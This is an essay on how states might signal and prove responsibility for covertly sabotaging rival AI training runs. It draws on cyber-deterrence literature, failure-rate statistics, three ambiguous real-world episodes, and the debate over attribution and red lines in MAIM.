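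Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, propose that a challenger deliberately give up one of its cyberweapons. The challenger privately sends the victim's leaders a demand and a description of a flaw in their systems that they didn't know about, without exploiting the flaw. The victim can confirm the flaw and then fix it, so the threat comes from any weapons the challenger still has. Neuman and Poznansky think this demonstrates skill, and that giving up a weapon the challenger can't get back demonstrates resolve. Giving up a more damaging weapon would suggest that the challenger cares more about the dispute. Because the message is private, the victim can give in without public humiliation.

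This proposal addresses several of the victim's difficulties, because the message contains a demand and no accident would produce an accurate description of a hidden flaw. But Neuman and Poznansky also expect the victim to be reasonably sure that the challenger's remaining weapons are at least as damaging as the one revealed. That would be false if the challenger had just given up its best weapon, or its only one. The challenger may also lose almost nothing by revealing the flaw, if the next software update was going to remove it anyway. In that case, a government that was bluffing could have sent the same message.

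Neuman and Poznansky concede that other operations may depend on the same flaw and that the victim may misunderstand the message. They also doubt that cyber threats can win large concessions, and say the United States wouldn't give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout. A government that expects its AI project to decide who dominates the world is unlikely to abandon it over one flaw it can now repair.

### Predicting the next failure

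A saboteur might try to prove its ability by announcing a failure in advance. Suppose a developer receives a message that its run will stop between three and four o'clock tomorrow afternoon, and it does. If ordinary interruptions occur at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the probability of at least one in t hours is

1 − e^(−λt)

Llama 3's training averaged 7.8 interruptions a day, or 0.325 an hour. At that rate, a forecast of an interruption in a particular hour would come true by chance 28% of the time, so a single correct forecast is almost useless as proof. Five correct forecasts in a row would happen by chance only 0.16% of the time. Even five correct forecasts would prove little on larger clusters, where ordinary failures are more frequent.

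| Training run | Average time between interruptions | One forecast correct by chance | Five in a row correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, on up to 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 28% | 0.16% |
| 100,000 GPUs, at the failure rate Salpekar and colleagues measured | 50 minutes | 70% | 17% |
| 100,000 GPUs, at the interval Salpekar and colleagues expect | 18 minutes | 96% | 83% |

The 0.16% chance of getting all five forecasts right by luck is also weaker evidence of sabotage than it looks. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 people who send such messages can stop the run, and these people succeed every time. After five correct forecasts, the probability that the sender is one of them is about 38%. A lucky streak also becomes more likely as a developer receives more threats. If 100 people each made five forecasts without touching the run, there would be a 15% chance that at least one of them got all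 five right.

The sender could make the signal more convincing by predicting the exact minute of a failure. On the Llama 3 run, one such forecast would come true by chance about 0.5% of the time, and two in a row about once in 34,000 attempts. But the sender would need precise control, and the developer would know exactly when to watch for an intruder. A correct forecast may also come from somebody who can observe the run but can't stop it, such as an employee who knows that a server is about to fail. Since failures cluster, even an outsider who learned that the run was failing unusually often that day could predict failures more accurately than the chance rates in the table.

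And a successful demonstration wouldn't be very frightening, since the run already stops about eight times a day.

A single private message describing a hidden alteration is much better proof than a series of forecasts, because the chance of correctly guessing that somebody changed a particular line of code on a particular date is negligible. But the message proves only that the sender knew about the alteration. The sender could have bought the information from whoever made the change, or could be an employee who found it and didn't report it. A government can identify itself by sending the message through its embassy, but it can then no longer plausibly deny responsibility to the victim, the party that matters most.

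### Taking credit for accidents

*Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) points out that the problem of attribution disappears if an attacker openly claims an attack. Some hackers have put their logos on the websites they broke into. A later study by the same researchers links the decision to claim an attack to the attacker's aims, according to UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*. Groups that want attention for a cause benefit from a public claim, while a state that wants to influence events may prefer to stay silent. A blackmailer only has to convince the victim, as when the hackers who broke into Sony told the company what they had stolen and what they wanted.

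These cases start with an obvious intrusion or theft. But a training run can stop without an attack, and anyone who hears about the failure can claim to have caused it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 disruptions is sabotage, half of all saboteurs claim their work, and somebody falsely claims 1% of accidents. Only about 5% of claims would then be true.

An anonymous group that wants to look powerful risks little by falsely claiming responsibility for a disruption. A government that did the same could suffer retaliation for what was only a broken network switch, so a government's claim deserves more weight. But a government that wanted to look capable could hint privately that it was responsible, in words it could later disown.

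The developer can test a claim of responsibility the way police test confessions, by keeping some details of the incident secret and asking the claimant for them. This is a reason to be careful about what it announces publicly. The test won't stop every false claim, because a saboteur who has proved responsibility for one attack can then claim several accidents as well. The developer would have good reason to believe these further claims, and would overestimate the extent of the saboteur's access.

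### Three ambiguous episodes

On 12 October 2020 a grid failure cut the power in Mumbai, while Indian and Chinese troops were in a standoff on the border in Ladakh. Early the next year Recorded Future's *China-Linked Group RedEcho Targets the Indian Power Sector* (2021) reported that hackers linked to China had targeted ten organisations that generate or transmit electricity in India. The New York Times connected the hacking to the blackout, and The Wire summarised the resulting theory that the blackout may have been a "show of force", timed to warn India against pressing its border claims too hard.

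The blackout and the hacking campaign are both well established, but the link between them isn't. Recorded Future told SearchSecurity that it could not confirm a link. The Record reported that the company's analysts thought the hackers were probably spying. The energy minister of Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, called the blackout sabotage. Deccan Herald reported that India's power minister, R. K. Singh, contradicted him a day later. According to NDTV, Singh said that two teams had investigated and blamed human error, although one had also found unrelated cyberattacks. The Free Press Journal reported that he dated the hacking attempt to November, a month after the blackout.

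Neither minister was a neutral witness. A state official may prefer to blame foreign hackers for a failure of the local grid, and the national government was trying to calm the border dispute. So Singh's statement doesn't completely rule out sabotage, but nobody has produced evidence for it. Even if it was sabotage, the blackout would have been a poor warning. According to Firstpost, Recorded Future notified the Indian government of its research on 10 February 2021, four months after the blackout. If Beijing intended a message and sent no private explanation, it left a foreign company and a newspaper to deliver it, and the Indian government officially rejected their version.

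The second episode involves intrusions that caused no known disruption. American officials say that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, gained access to ports, water utilities and other infrastructure so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China has publicly denied involvement. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Most of the Americans present reportedly took this as a tacit admission and a warning.

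That interpretation is plausible, but it comes from one side's account of remarks that the newspaper described as indirect and somewhat ambiguous. If it is right, the episode resembles the secret communication that Carson and Yarhi-Milo describe more than the Mumbai blackout does. The Americans already knew that the intrusions were deliberate and were confident about who was responsible. The Chinese officials' remarks supplied the missing connection to a particular dispute. The Americans had also been removing the intruders since discovering them, so the warning came after the capability had begun to lose its value.

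In the third case, a president denied an attack that his listeners may still have suspected. On 29 August 2019, an Iranian rocket exploded during launch preparations. The next day, President Trump published a detailed photograph of the damaged site, said the United States "was not involved in the catastrophic accident", and wished Iran good luck in finding out what had happened. Iran's government said its experts blamed a technical fault.

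Some observers took the message as a taunt or a hint of American sabotage, but it could equally have been a truthful denial with a joke attached. The New York Times had reported that February that the United States was running a secret programme to sabotage Iranian rockets, which made the hint more believable, but Iran's rockets also had a long record of ordinary failures. The photograph proved that the United States could observe the launch site closely, but not that it could damage a rocket there. If the explosion was an accident, the president may have gained a little of a saboteur's reputation without sabotaging anything, and the Iranians may have spent time searching for a nonexistent intruder.

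### The dispute over ambiguity in MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues want attacks to be hard to detect, but they also want everyone to know that states are ready to attack. A victim who doesn't recognise an attack won't escalate, but won't be deterred by it either.

Wildeford and Delaney list clear attribution among the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks it. But the roles are different in the two cases. In a nuclear war, the victim of the first strike has to know whom to hit back. Under MAIM, the saboteur carries out the threat, and it knows whose project it is attacking. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would dare to sabotage American projects, since the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A saboteur that expects to remain unidentified has less reason to fear such a response. Difficult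 attribution therefore makes an individual attack safer for the saboteur, but also less useful as a warning.

Their objection about red lines is stronger. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI development advances in small steps, and a state can keep taking the next one without ever clearly crossing a line. MIRI, which doesn't rely on the attribution argument, makes the same point. It adds that a rival would struggle to monitor a line even if both sides agreed on it, because developers can't reliably predict what their own models will be able to do, and a model can improve considerably after its main training. MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it could detect only with those inspections.

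If the line is unclear, even a victim who recognises the sabotage and knows its author may not know what to stop doing.

Defenders of MAIM have answered in unsigned comments beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article. One commenter, who uses "we" when discussing the paper, proposes drawing the red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The commenter expects such an effort to take months, giving rivals time to discover and disrupt it, and suggests that governments could refine the line through official and unofficial talks. MIRI, responding to the same example from Hendrycks, objects that the process might move too fast for anyone to react. It also thinks that a line drawn so late leaves very little margin for error, because acceptable uses, such as automated software development, are only a short step from a decisive strategic advantage.

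An agreed line would at least make clear what the saboteur is demanding, which a stopped run doesn't, but it wouldn't help the victim recognise sabotage. Another comment partly avoids this problem by counting the theft of a model as sabotage, since theft narrows the gap between rivals. Theft does this even if the victim never finds out, and so does covert damage that delays a project. Sabotage can therefore hold a rival back without communicating anything, though MIRI argues that delay alone won't deter a state that believes its survival is at stake.

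The most promising way to reconcile signaling with deniability is for a government to announce which projects it intends to disrupt, then refuse to confirm or deny any particular attack. Rivals would know who was making the threat and what they had to avoid. The announcement would also tie the government's hands in Fearon's sense, because its citizens could punish it for backing down, at least if they could tell whether it had followed through. Each attack would remain ambiguous enough to give both sides an excuse not to escalate.

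Such a policy would change how victims interpret ordinary failures. Suppose the announcement leads a developer to raise its estimate of the share of disruptions caused by sabotage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. If it then found an unapproved change in the access records, with the likelihood ratio of 20 used earlier, the probability of sabotage would rise to 29%, compared with 2% without the announcement. On the earlier figures, a 29% probability is enough to justify halting the run for an audit. The threat could therefore slow the project even if the government never attacked it.

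But 71% of those alarms would be false, and the government that made the announcement would be the obvious suspect each time. Its denials would be hard to believe, since it had promised to deny everything. Another state could also sabotage the project and expect the announcing government to be blamed. The policy also deters developers only to the extent that they benefit from obeying it. A developer that doesn't cross the red line and still suffers eight unexplained stops a day may conclude that its rival is attacking it regardless.

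The threat also needs backing to be credible. Gartzke and Lindsay observe that the United States keeps its warnings about cyberattacks vague and relies on its other military forces to make them credible, since those forces remain effective when an enemy knows about them. In MAIM, the threat of physical attack fills this role. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles, and a rival can verify that without learning how to prevent it. Deterrence would then come mostly from the visible ability to destroy a datacentre, while covert sabotage would mainly delay training. Relying on the threat of physical attack would also bring back the danger of war that covert methods were supposed to avoid.

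A government could reduce the confusion by privately proving its responsibility after each attack while denying it in public. The victim would then know the failure was deliberate and could ask what would make the attacks stop. But the victim could also publish the proof, so the public denial would remain credible only as long as the victim kept quiet.
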